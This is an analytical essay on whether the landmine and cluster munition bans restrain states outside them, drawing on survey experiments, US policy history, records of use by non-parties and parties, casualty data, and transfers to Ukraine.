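A ban changes the behavior of a state outside it only when the weapon is moderately useful to that state. But once a ban exists, such states show the same restraint whether the weapon is slightly or moderately useful, so restraint alone doesn't show whether the ban caused it. A government can also start using the weapon when a war begins, even though the stigma is as strong as before.

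Timing can help separate the explanations. If an army stopped using a weapon when a better one became available, the more likely reason is that it no longer needed the old one. If it stopped soon after a campaign or a treaty, with no change in its equipment or enemies, pressure is more plausible. The army's own view is better evidence. When commanders say they want a weapon and civilian leaders refuse it, the government is making a real sacrifice. A third test is to compare similar weapons. The landmine ban covers antipersonnel mines but not mines designed to be set off by vehicles, so a state outside the treaty that gave up only antipersonnel mines may be responding to the norm. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of mine do different jobs.

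War is the hardest test of a ban's stigma because it makes the weapon more valuable. The strongest evidence of stigma is a government refusing to use a weapon it needs in war. But wartime use doesn't prove that the ban had no effect, because the ban may have delayed the decision or limited where and how the army used the weapon.

None of these tests fully separates the treaty from the campaign that produced it. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Campaigners may also have changed how useful armies thought mines were, since their technical studies disputed the military case for mines as well as the moral one. If a campaign convinces an army that mines are nearly useless and the army gives them up, low need is the immediate reason, but the campaign still caused the army's restraint.

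### What survey experiments have found

Researchers can test the domestic channel more directly by giving randomly chosen groups of people different information and comparing their answers. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports the most relevant experiment. Since 2017, the US government had been trying to discredit the nuclear ban among a public that mostly favoured disarmament. The experiment, with about 1,200 American respondents, measured whether official criticism of the treaty, or information about the views of social groups, turned people against it.

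Both kinds of message reduced support for the nuclear ban treaty. Official criticism had the largest effect when it gave substantive reasons, such as the treaty's consequences for security or for existing institutions. But neither kind did much to change people's opposition to nuclear weapons. Support for the treaty seems easier to weaken than dislike of the weapons. A government that wants to stay outside a ban may therefore not have to defend the weapon if it can persuade voters that the treaty is a bad way to get rid of it.

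Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) tested how robust the experiment's effects were in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons responded in *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, restating their main conclusion that most Americans want to eliminate nuclear weapons but that opposing messages can significantly weaken their support for the treaty.

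The same three researchers had earlier surveyed about 1,300 people in Japan, and roughly three quarters wanted their country to join the nuclear ban. Japan relies on American nuclear protection and has not joined. Majority support is evidently not enough to make a government join when it sees the issue as part of an alliance it depends on.

An older experiment, *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013), tested Americans' support for using nuclear weapons. Participants read about a plan to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. When a nuclear and a conventional strike were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success and the conventional one 45 per cent, about half did. Many people were averse to nuclear weapons, but a large military advantage overcame that aversion for a good number of them.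 *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) found that about 60 per cent of Americans would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it ended a war and saved 20,000 American soldiers.

None of these experiments tested the question that matters most to ban advocates, which is whether people are less willing to have their own army use a weapon when they know that most states have banned it. Herzog and colleagues tested how criticism affects support for a treaty, and the other two studies tested how military advantage affects support for a weapon. Researchers could test the question directly by telling only half the respondents that most of the world's states have banned a weapon, then asking everyone whether their own army should use it. Even a large difference between the two groups would show only how people answer a survey, and they might answer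 differently with their own soldiers under attack.

### The sceptical case and Bower's answer

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and national interest, expect major powers to obey a norm when they give up little by doing so. Goldsmith and Posner (2005) make a related argument about international law in general. In *The Limits of International Law*, they argue that much of what looks like obedience is a coincidence of interest, in which each state does what suits it and the rule makes no difference. On this view, a major power that never joined a ban and doesn't use the weapon probably had no reason to use it.

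Some supporters of bans accept part of this. Rutherford thought that most states that sign a ban like the one on landmines "give up nothing they need to defend themselves", and that their security depended on mines no more than on expanding bullets. He still expected bans to make these weapons politically harder to use and economically more expensive. This fits the realist view, because a small added burden will stop a government from using a weapon only if the weapon has little value to it.

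The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group in Washington that opposed the landmine ban, argued during the Obama administration's review of US policy that a ban would seriously weaken the country's ability to defend itself and its allies, particularly in Korea. If that is right, any restraint the United States showed is harder to explain by a low need for mines. But the policy announced in 2014 kept an exception for Korea, where the military case for mines was strongest. Someone sceptical of the ban's influence would expect the United States to keep mines where it needed them most.

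In *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines* (2000), the law professor Kenneth Anderson, who had run Human Rights Watch's arms division, questioned the idea that the campaigners spoke for a worldwide public. He saw non-governmental groups and international organizations as lending each other legitimacy, though voters had chosen neither. If he is right, a major power can resist the campaign with less political damage at home than the campaign's prominence suggests.

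Bower replies that outsiders don't ignore a ban, although realists should expect them to. According to E-International Relations' review of his 2017 book, *Norms Without the Great Powers*, he found that several non-parties had adopted part of the landmine norm and supported an eventual complete ban. They had to respond to expectations that they officially rejected. He also acknowledged that some of them tried to get around the treaty through other legal arrangements, which would narrow the conditions for using mines but not end their use.

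This is a good answer to the claim that norms have no effect on outsiders, but a weaker one to the claim that the effect is small. A government can support a ban at some unspecified date without giving anything up. The argument also risks counting too much as influence. If restricting mines and arguing for an exception both count as a non-party's response to the norm, then almost anything short of silence supports the theory. Decisions that require a government to give something up, such as destroying usable mines or refusing them to commanders who want them, would be much better evidence.

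The book's other case, the International Criminal Court, gives a better idea of where the theory should fail. The court, which prosecutes individuals for genocide and other grave crimes, also began without the United States, Russia or China. Bower found that the landmine ban had changed states' behaviour more than the court had, and he didn't think the complexity of the issue could explain the difference by itself. The court intrudes more on national sovereignty, and it depends on states' resources, which gives powerful states more ways to obstruct it. By contrast, campaigners and member states can monitor landmines largely without the major powers' help.

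Bower also considered what would have happened if the major powers had supported the two treaties from the start, and concluded that going ahead without them had not, on balance, harmed either cause. For landmines, their support would probably have required exceptions, such as the one the United States wanted for Korea. The choice was between a weaker rule that might have legally bound a country with a large stockpile of landmines and a complete ban that could influence that country only through outside pressure. Whether the complete ban was the better choice depends on how much mine use the exceptions would have allowed and how well outside pressure works during a war.

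## The landmine ban and the states outside it

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed nearly all of their antipersonnel mines, but several governments outside it still make and lay such mines. *Landmine Monitor*, which the International Campaign to Ban Landmines has published every year since 1999, is the main record of this destruction, production and use. The 2026 edition came out on 24 November.

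### What the parties destroyed and cleared

A party must destroy its stockpile within four years of joining and clear its mined land within ten. Most parties have met the stockpile deadline. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and that 157 of the 162 parties say they have no stockpile. Greece missed its deadline in 2008 and Ukraine missed its own in 2010, and both are still in breach. Ukraine destroyed more than 3.4 million mines by 2020 but last reported having almost as many left.

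Armies would have destroyed some of the 55 million mines without the treaty. They scrap old mines for their own reasons, and the United States destroyed more than 3 million in the late 1990s without joining. But parties also gave up the right to buy replacements, which was a real concession for any army that still wanted mines.

Clearance has gone more slowly. Thirty-two parties have finished since 1999, most recently Croatia in March 2026. In 2014 the parties set a goal of finishing everywhere by 2025. Only five more had finished by late 2025, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), and 26 of the 32 countries with current deadlines had been working on clearance for at least 20 years. The treaty allows extensions, so a country can miss its original deadline without violating it. Between January and October 2025, thirteen countries asked for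 more time.

In 2024 parties declared about 1,115 square kilometres of suspected land safe and destroyed at least 105,640 mines in the process. They declared about 80 per cent of that land safe through non-technical survey, in which teams check records and interview residents without searching the ground. This lets farmers return to land that was never mined, but it means the total is a poor measure of how much demining took place. Parties declared less land safe in 2025, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

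The United States has not joined the landmine ban, but it has paid for much of the work of clearing mines. In 2024 it was among the three largest donors to mine clearance and related aid, along with Germany and the European Union. Its freeze on foreign aid in 2025 disrupted clearance programmes around the world.

### Parties accused of using mines

For most of the treaty's history, parties rarely used mines. The clearest early breach was in Yemen, whose government admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid mines during a 2011 uprising.

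Ukraine's breach is much more serious. In 2022 its forces apparently fired rockets that scattered small plastic mines around Izium, which Russia then occupied. Human Rights Watch linked the mines to at least 11 civilian casualties, and a United Nations commission of inquiry also found that Ukraine had probably used them. Ukraine promised to investigate but had published no result by late 2025. By then, soldiers on both sides were posting evidence that Ukrainian drones were dropping mines, and one volunteer group had raised money to make 10,000 mines with 3D printers. Human Rights Watch now states without qualification that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used antipersonnel mines. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty doesn't allow suspension.

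Thailand accuses Cambodia, also a party to the treaty, of laying mines on their disputed border in July 2025. Several Thai soldiers lost a foot or a leg. Cambodia replies that the mines are old and lay on its own territory. A British mine expert judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for no more than a few months. Thailand used the treaty's procedure to ask Cambodia for an explanation, and Cambodia answered through the UN Secretary-General in October, but the exchange did not settle what had happened.

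The treaty has no inspectors and no penalties, and more than 50 parties have not passed adequate laws to punish violations at home. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines called the response of other parties to the recent crises "relatively muted". Downs and colleagues would expect this weakness in a deep treaty without enforcement. Ukraine kept most of its promises while they were easy to keep, then broke them during Russia's invasion, and other governments did little to penalize it.

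### Mines outside the treaty

The largest non-parties have behaved very differently from one another.

| Country | Known use since 1997 | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Chechnya from 1999; Ukraine, extensively, from 2022 | Active |
| Myanmar | Every year since at least 1999 | Active |
| India | Border with Pakistan, 2001–02 | Active |
| Pakistan | Border with India, 2001–02 | Not known to be active, but not renounced |
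| China | None confirmed | Not known to be active, but not renounced |
| North Korea | Its borders with South Korea and China, most recently since 2023 | Not known to be active, but not renounced |
| Iran | Its borders with Afghanistan and Pakistan, 2024–25 | Not known to be active, but not renounced |
| South Korea | None confirmed | New type in development |
| United States | Afghanistan, 2002 | None since 1997 |

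Around 2000, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines listed roughly a dozen governments as likely users of antipersonnel mines. By 2010 it could confirm only one, Myanmar. The end of several wars contributed to that fall, and the treaty may have too. Angola signed the treaty in 1997 and went on laying mines until its civil war ended in 2002. India and Pakistan mined their border when they came close to war at the end of 2001, and stopped when the crisis passed.

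Wars have since brought mines back. Syria and Libya used them in 2011. Russia has used at least 13 types in Ukraine since 2022, some made as recently as 2021. Myanmar's army has laid more mines as its civil war has spread since the 2021 coup. North Korea kept laying mines on its side of the demilitarized zone in 2024, even after accidental explosions killed or injured its own soldiers.

China has not fought a large war since the treaty opened for signature, so the fact that it has not used mines is weak evidence of what it would do in such a war.

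More than 50 states have made antipersonnel mines at some time, and about 40 have stopped. Thirty-six of those joined the treaty, while Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped without joining. The campaign's 2025 list had 12 countries that either made mines or had not ruled it out. The 2026 list has 15, and Poland, which left the treaty in February, is among those that appear to be making mines now.

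Some non-parties are modernizing their mines. In 2021 the Indian army began receiving 700,000 new Indian-made mines to replace an older model. In 2024 a South Korean company displayed a mine that is fired from artillery, and mass production is expected in 2030 or 2031, according to government budget documents. Neither country was fighting a major war when it made these plans, so the revival of mines is not limited to armies under attack.

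Singapore Technologies Engineering, a manufacturer with links to Singapore's government, announced in 2015 that it no longer designed, made or sold antipersonnel mines. But the government still refuses to rule out production. In 2024 it voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty but argued that a blanket ban "may be counterproductive".

**Exports.** The legal trade in antipersonnel mines had almost disappeared by the early 2000s. Much of the decline came from decisions that governments made before the treaty existed. The United States stopped exports in 1992, and Russia, Israel, China and India had all announced full or partial halts by the end of 1997. The treaty then removed most of the remaining customers, but it did not end the trade. Iran recently advertised mines for sale, and the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

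Nobody outside these governments can check how many mines they have stockpiled. The campaign's long-standing estimates are about 26 million for Russia, 6 million for Pakistan, 4 to 5 million for India and 3 million for the United States. It once put China's stockpile at 110 million, but China said in 2014 that it had fewer than 5 million. The campaign's estimate for all non-parties fell from about 160 million in the late 1990s to under 50 million. Most of that fall may come from correcting the estimate for China, which was very uncertain.

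Diplomatic support for the treaty has grown more steadily than restraint. The UN General Assembly resolution on the treaty passed by 142 votes to none in 1997, with 18 abstentions, and by 173 to one in 2024, with 14 abstentions and only Russia voting against. More than a dozen countries voted for the resolution in several years before joining the treaty, so a vote can be a step towards membership. But voting for the resolution does not commit a government to anything. India abstains, saying each year that it shares the treaty's humanitarian aims but has special security needs.

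### The United States

American landmine policy is the best test of the ban's influence, because the United States has fought several wars since 1997, can afford alternatives to mines and explains its decisions in public. Presidents have changed the policy many times.

In 1997 President Bill Clinton refused to sign the treaty, saying that he had to protect American troops, above all in Korea. He also told the Pentagon to look for alternatives to antipersonnel mines. In 1998 his administration promised to join by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable ones.

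In 2004, President George W. Bush dropped that goal because, officials said, the treaty would deprive the armed forces of a capability they needed. Unlike the treaty, his policy distinguished mines by how long they stay dangerous. After 2010, it ruled out "persistent" mines, which remain active until something sets them off or someone removes them. It allowed the use anywhere in the world of mines that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Both rules covered antipersonnel and antivehicle mines, although the treaty bans only antipersonnel mines.

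In 2014, President Barack Obama brought American policy close to the treaty's terms. The United States would no longer make or buy antipersonnel mines, would not use them outside Korea, and would destroy those it did not need there. Officials cited the harm to civilians and said that conditions in Korea were unique. The administration adopted these limits even though General Martin Dempsey, the country's most senior military officer, had told Congress a few months earlier that mines were an important tool for American forces.

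In 2020 the first Trump administration loosened the US limits on landmines. The Pentagon had concluded that the old limits left a "critical capability gap" at a time of growing competition between major powers. Vic Mercado, a senior Pentagon official, said when announcing the change that mines were a tool the military "cannot responsibly forgo", particularly against a large enemy force early in a war. The new policy let commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere but kept the ban on persistent ones. Mercado presented the self-destruct feature as a protection for civilians, which suggests that officials still felt they had to answer the humanitarian objection.

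In 2022, President Joe Biden restored most of the 2014 limits, again with an exception for Korea. His administration cited landmines' disproportionate effect on civilians and contrasted its policy with Russia's conduct in Ukraine, according to *'Devastating': Amnesty Rips Hegseth Memo Reversing Limits on Landmines*, an article from Common Dreams, an American news site critical of the military. The administration also promised not to export mines, or to help anyone outside Korea do what the treaty prohibits.

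In 2024 the same administration broke that promise. It announced on 20 November, and again on 2 December, that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russian infantry were now advancing on foot in small groups and that Ukraine needed something to slow them down. Officials stressed that the mines would become inactive after a limited time. Within about two months Ukrainian soldiers were posting pictures of American artillery shells that each carry 36 mines.

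On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the Biden policy in a memo that the Washington Post later obtained. He called mines a "force multiplier" in one of the most dangerous periods the country had faced. The memo removed the geographic limits, gave combatant commanders authority to use the mines, and allowed only "inoperable or unsafe" mines to be destroyed.

Photographs from the Iranian city of Shiraz in March 2026 suggest that American aircraft dropped mines there during the war with Iran. The suspected system, Gator, can scatter both antitank and antipersonnel mines, but the photographs showed only antitank mines. A weapons analyst quoted in Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons': Evidence Reveals US May Be Dropping Landmines on Iran* said other mines might not have been found. *Landmine Monitor 2026* lists the United States only as a possible user.

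This history doesn't fit well with Bower's idea that each concession becomes the starting point for the next argument. Democratic presidents tightened the rules and Republican presidents loosened them. Obama's limits lasted under six years, and Biden's lasted two and a half before Biden's own administration made an exception. The rule against persistent mines lasted longer, from 2004 through the 2020 change, perhaps because the military lost little by keeping it.

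American forces' conduct changed much less than the policy. From 2004 to 2014, and again from 2020 to 2022, a president could have authorized the use of self-destructing antipersonnel mines in Iraq, Afghanistan or elsewhere without changing any rule. There is no confirmed use in either period, and a formal American ban cannot explain that restraint.

### Casualties

News about the treaty most often includes the number of people killed or injured each year by mines and other leftover explosives. *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет*, an article from the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, reports that the number of mine victims worldwide reached a five-year high. The figures in the table come from successive editions of *Landmine Monitor*, and the rounded ones vary slightly between editions because late reports keep arriving.

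| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 9,200 |
| 2013 | About 3,400, the lowest |
| 2016 | More than 8,600 |
| 2020 | About 7,100 |
| 2021 | About 5,500 |
| 2022 | About 4,700 |
| 2023 | About 5,800 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Neither the fall in the figures to 2013 nor their later rise proves that the treaty worked or failed.

A few wars drive the world total of landmine casualties. In Myanmar, recorded casualties rose from 545 in 2022 to 2,029 in 2024, according to BNI's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. That increase nearly equals the rise in the world total over the same two years. Syria accounts for most of the increase in 2025. Its casualties rose from 1,015 to 1,602, mainly because people were returning to mined land after the Assad government fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global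 land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Peace can therefore raise casualties for a time even if nobody lays another mine. Myanmar and Syria, neither of them a party to the ban, together had half of the world's recorded casualties in 2025.

The total also includes many weapons the treaty does not cover, such as unexploded shells and antivehicle mines. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 but only about a quarter of the total. Improvised mines, mostly the work of armed groups that can't join a treaty between states, caused 2,077. They were still the largest cause in 2025, with 1,530 casualties, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*.

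Even a complete count of casualties would not show how many mines armies were laying. The campaign describes the mining of Ukraine as the most widespread use of antipersonnel mines in decades, yet Ukraine recorded only 275 casualties in 2025, fewer than Afghanistan, where most of the danger comes from older wars. Many civilians have left the areas near the Ukrainian front, and armies seldom publish the causes of their losses. The counts also depend heavily on who collects the data. The Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026), published in June, listed 745 casualties for Myanmar from a single source, while the final figure, from several sources, was 1,891.

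Long-term casualty figures from a single country can be more informative. In Cambodia, a party to the treaty since 1999, annual casualties fell from more than 1,000 in the late 1990s to a few dozen in the early 2020s. Clearance, which the treaty requires and encourages donors to fund, surely contributed. But Cambodia's civil war also ended in 1998, and demining had begun years before the treaty.

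### How much of the restraint the ban explains

Bower traces how governments outside the treaty reached their decisions but does not estimate how many mines they would have laid without it. A statistical estimate like those for the IMF's currency rules would be difficult because only a few states outside the treaty fight a war in any given year, and those that do differ in almost every respect that matters.

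Military need alone explains much of the pattern. Russia, Myanmar, India and Pakistan all laid mines when they were at war or expected to be. Ukraine, a party to the ban, did the same when it was invaded. If the ban had put heavy pressure on states outside it, at least some of them should have held back in a war where mines were useful to them, but clear examples are hard to find.

The United States fought for two decades in Iraq and Afghanistan with hardly any antipersonnel mines, but it had little use for them there. These were mostly wars against insurgents, and minefields would have hindered American troops, who needed to move freely along roads and among civilians. Drones, sensors and air strikes could also do much of what mines had once done. American forces had scattered more than 100,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War, but a 2002 review by the US General Accounting Office, which audits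 the government for Congress, found no evidence in military records that they had caused enemy casualties. The review also reported that some commanders had avoided using mines for fear of hurting or slowing down their own troops.

American forces scattered antitank mines, which the landmine ban does not cover, in 1991 and may not have done so again until 2026. They last used antipersonnel mines in 2002, so they seem to have gone longer without the legal weapon than without the stigmatized one. This suggests that both went unused mainly because American forces had little need for them, though antitank mines were even less useful against insurgents, who have no tanks.

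The landmine ban probably did restrain the United States during the war in Ukraine, for as long as American officials thought Ukraine could manage without antipersonnel mines. The United States had been sending Ukraine antitank mines for some time before it first sent antipersonnel mines in November 2024, although it had both in its stockpile and both were useful against the Russian army. The most likely reasons for the delay are Biden's own policy on antipersonnel mines and Ukraine's membership of the treaty, and neither would have existed without the campaign for a ban.

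The case that the ban influenced production and trade is also fairly strong. A large market disappeared when most armies gave up the weapon, and four non-parties stopped making it. Governments could accept these changes without giving up much military capability. The ban probably sped up the changes and kept some of them in place, but India's new mines and the American decisions of 2024 and 2025 show how readily governments abandon such limits once they expect to need the weapon.

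## Cluster munition use and transfers by states outside the ban

No investigation has confirmed that a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions used the weapon after joining. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), 42 parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions. Governments outside the convention have used cluster munitions in most years since 2008, and the United States shipped them to Ukraine despite its own legal limits on exports. War explains much of this, as it does for landmines. But in 2008 the United States also set itself a deadline for giving up most of its cluster munitions, and its actions as the deadline approached are a useful test of how much stigma counts against military need.

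### The weapon and the definition

Cluster munitions, which can be bombs, rockets, missiles or artillery shells, open in the air and release smaller explosives called submunitions or bomblets. Armies value them against infantry, vehicles and guns spread over open ground. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing and can go off years later when somebody steps on them or picks them up.

The failure rate is the share of bomblets that become duds. One common American artillery shell carries 88 bomblets, so it leaves about four duds at a failure rate of 5 per cent and about one at 1 per cent. An M26 rocket carries 644, so a launcher that fires its full load of 12 rockets leaves almost 390 duds at 5 per cent.

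Bomblets tend to fail to explode more often in war than on a test range, because in war they land in mud, snow or trees and may be decades old. The US Congressional Research Service has noted that manufacturers claim failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent, while clearance specialists have often reported 10 to 30 per cent.

The convention sets no acceptable failure rate. It covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms, but exempts a munition that meets all of these conditions:

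- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each can detect and attack a single target
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if it fails to explode

Two European antitank shells qualify for the exemption, the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, each of which carries two submunitions. Germany, France and Sweden could therefore join the ban without giving up their newest weapons of this kind. Other exemptions cover munitions that release only smoke or flares, and those made solely for air defence. The convention also does not cover mines, including the antitank mines that American aircraft apparently dropped on Shiraz in 2026.

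### Use since 2008

Every government that investigators have confirmed as a user since states adopted the convention in May 2008 was outside it at the time.

| Period | User | Place |
|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Russia and Georgia | Georgia |
| December 2009 | United States | Yemen |
| February 2011 | Thailand | Cambodia |
| 2011 | Gaddafi government | Libya |
| 2012–2024 | Assad government, with Russian support from 2015 | Syria |
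| 2012 and 2015 | Sudan | Southern Sudan's border region |
| 2014–15 | Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed separatists | Eastern Ukraine |
| 2015–17 | Saudi-led coalition | Yemen |
| 2019 | Forces of Khalifa Haftar | Libya |
| 2020 | Armenia and Azerbaijan | Nagorno-Karabakh war |
| From 2022 | Russia and Ukraine | Ukraine |
| From about 2022 | Military government | Myanmar |
| 2025 | Thailand | Cambodia |
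| 2026 | Iran | Israel |

Russia has fired old and newly developed cluster munitions into Ukraine since invading in February 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. Neither government accepts that the weapon is unlawful. Russia argues that humanitarian problems come from improper use, and Ukraine's military says it follows the laws of war when it uses cluster munitions, according to Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*.

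The Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaign that monitors the convention, named Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Iran used cluster munitions repeatedly against Israel in 2026, and The National reports that three of the attacks killed at least eight people. Myanmar's air force dropped locally made cluster bombs filled with modified mortar rounds, and some hit camps for displaced people, according to DVB's *Cluster Munition Monitor highlights Myanmar bombing campaigns and Thai border conflict* (2026).

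According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Thailand Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, Thailand acknowledged the humanitarian concerns about cluster munitions and voted for the annual UN resolution on the convention in 2021. But in July 2025 it used them against Cambodia, and a military spokesperson confirmed the use. Cambodia says Thailand used them again near the Preah Vihear temple that December.

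The scale of the Thai attacks is uncertain. A Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) put the number of Thai bomblets at 6 to 7 million. If each shell held 88 bomblets, Thailand would have had to fire about 70,000 to 80,000 shells. The official represents one side in the conflict, and no independent source has confirmed his figure.

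The coalition could not verify several other allegations, which concern cluster munition use by Israel in Lebanon, by Israel or the United States in Iran, by Pakistan in Afghanistan, and by Yemen's Houthi forces against Israel.

Mali may be the first party to break the ban on use. Two air strikes in northern Mali in May 2026 scattered bomblets from Russian-made bombs, according to *Mali Conflict Enters Dangerous New Phase With Banned Cluster Bombs*, by the French public broadcaster RFI. Mali's army claimed both strikes but did not specify the weapons. Russia's Africa Corps fights alongside the army, and RFI attributes the strikes to the army and its Russian allies. The coalition says it could not establish who was responsible. Mine Action Review, a research project on clearance, argues that Mali would be in breach even if Russian personnel had dropped the bombs, because a party is responsible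 for foreign forces it contracts.

**Casualties.** Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, the third-highest annual total in records going back to 2010. The highest was 1,172, in 2022. New attacks caused 946 of the 2025 casualties and leftover bomblets caused 117. At least 927 were in Ukraine. Because so many were in one war, the annual total, like the one for landmines, is weak evidence of how most states outside the ban behave.

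The coalition recorded only 314 casualties in 2024, but the two years are not quite comparable. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) left soldiers out of the 2024 total because reports of military casualties were unreliable. In 2025, civilians made up 87 per cent of casualties whose status was known. If the same proportion applies to casualties whose status was unknown, about 925 civilians were killed or injured in 2025, still almost three times as many as in 2024.

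### Shipments to Ukraine and Russia

The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, without disclosing the quantities. Ukraine had been asking for them since 2022. President Joe Biden called the first transfer a difficult decision and said that Ukraine was running out of ammunition. Cluster shells could fill the gap while factories made additional ordinary ones.

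Since 2009, the annual American defence budget has barred exports of cluster munitions that leave more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. The Pentagon promised to send shells with a tested failure rate of no more than 2.35 per cent, which is low for cluster munitions but more than twice the limit. Biden approved the transfer under a separate law that allows military aid if the president finds it vital to American security. That July, the House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against an attempt to stop the transfer.

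In return, Ukraine promised not to fire the shells into cities or into Russia, to record where it used them, and to clear those areas after the war. These promises partly addressed the humanitarian objection, but the limits on exports were still waived once Ukraine ran short of shells.

Russia also appears to have received cluster munitions from abroad. Munitions made in North Korea turned up in Ukraine in 2025, but the coalition did not know at the time whether North Korean troops had fired them or Russia had acquired them. Its 2026 report describes them as evidence of a transfer, though the timing remains unclear.

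In 2026, the United States and Türkiye disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The Turkish plan, part of a $256 million deal, needs American consent because the weapons are of American design. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) lists what Türkiye offered. The last column of the table applies a 5 per cent failure rate.

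| Weapon | Number offered | Bomblets in each | Total bomblets | Duds at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M39 missile | 70 | 950 | 66,500 | About 3,300 |
| M26 rocket | 2,524 | 644 | 1,625,456 | About 81,000 |
| M509A1 artillery shell | 47,000 | 180 | 8,460,000 | 423,000 |
| Total | 49,594 | | 10,151,956 | About 508,000 |

Even a failure rate of 1 per cent would leave about 100,000 duds. In 1994 the US Army retired the guns that fired the M509A1, so most of the package is more than thirty years old and could fail much more often.

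Türkiye had long declared that it would not use or transfer cluster munitions, according to Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US congress records show*. In early August, the State Department told Congress that it was ready to approve a Turkish transfer of the weapons to Ukraine. US consent takes effect automatically unless both chambers vote to block it within 15 days, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine purchases 70 ATACMS missiles from Türkiye* (2026), and both chambers were in recess. Consent does not guarantee delivery, and Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said later in August that negotiations were still going on, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*.

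### Members that fight beside users or let the weapons pass

Like the landmine ban, the convention forbids parties to help anyone do what it prohibits. Allies of the United States, including Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan, worried that this would make joint operations impossible and pressed for an exception. The result was Article 21, which allows a party's troops to take part in operations with a non-party that might use cluster munitions. The party still may not itself use, acquire or transfer these weapons, or expressly ask for their use when it alone controls the choice of munition.

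The same article requires each party to tell its non-party allies about these obligations and to "make its best efforts to discourage" the use of cluster munitions. The British campaign group Article 36 argues that condemning documented use is part of this duty.

Governments disagree about how far Article 21's exception for joint operations goes. Canada's law lets Canadian officers serving with an ally direct an operation in which the ally might use cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch and several parties to the treaty think the ban on assistance still applies in full during joint operations, so that Article 21 protects a soldier who takes part in one but not a soldier who helps with a cluster munition attack.

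Some of the American cluster munitions crossed Germany, a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, on their way to Ukraine. The convention does not mention transit. It defines a transfer as moving munitions into or out of a country and also handing over ownership and control, so an American convoy carrying American shells across Germany does not clearly count as one. More than 30 states have said that the convention's ban on assistance covers transit anyway. Others, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, have disagreed.

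German President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the convention as foreign minister in 2008, responded to the shipments by saying that Germany should not stand in the way of the United States. Britain, Canada, Spain and New Zealand said they opposed cluster munitions but did not penalize the United States for sending them.

Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine buys 70 ATACMS missiles, other US weapons from Turkey* names a Bulgarian firm, VTIC International, among the companies due to handle the Turkish transfer. Bulgaria is a party to the convention, which requires parties to prevent and punish prohibited activity by people and companies under their jurisdiction. Press reports also described a Greek plan to supply Ukraine through the Czech Republic, another party, but the coalition could not confirm that any weapons had moved.

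### American policy and the evidence for stigma

In June 2008, about three weeks after states adopted the convention in Dublin, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy that barred American forces from using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded, effective after 2018. Nearly the entire American stockpile did not meet that standard.

The timing suggests that the Dublin talks influenced the decision. But the Pentagon had already adopted a 1 per cent goal for new weapons in 2001, well before Norway began its process. The policy also required little of the Pentagon at first, because it delayed the main sacrifice for ten years.

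The US Army bought a rocket warhead that scatters about 180,000 tungsten fragments instead of bomblets, so it leaves no explosive duds. The Army paid for this replacement while it still had a large stock of the old rockets, which is some of the strongest evidence that concern about cluster munitions influenced a state outside the ban.

As the deadline approached, the Pentagon decided it did not have enough replacements. On 30 November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan dropped the deadline and let senior commanders approve use of the existing stock. In his memo, he called cluster munitions "legitimate weapons with clear military utility". Officials were thinking mainly of a large war, such as one in Korea. The Pentagon had kept the limit for nine years while American forces fought insurgents, but abandoned it before it would have taken weapons away from commanders planning for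 a stronger enemy.

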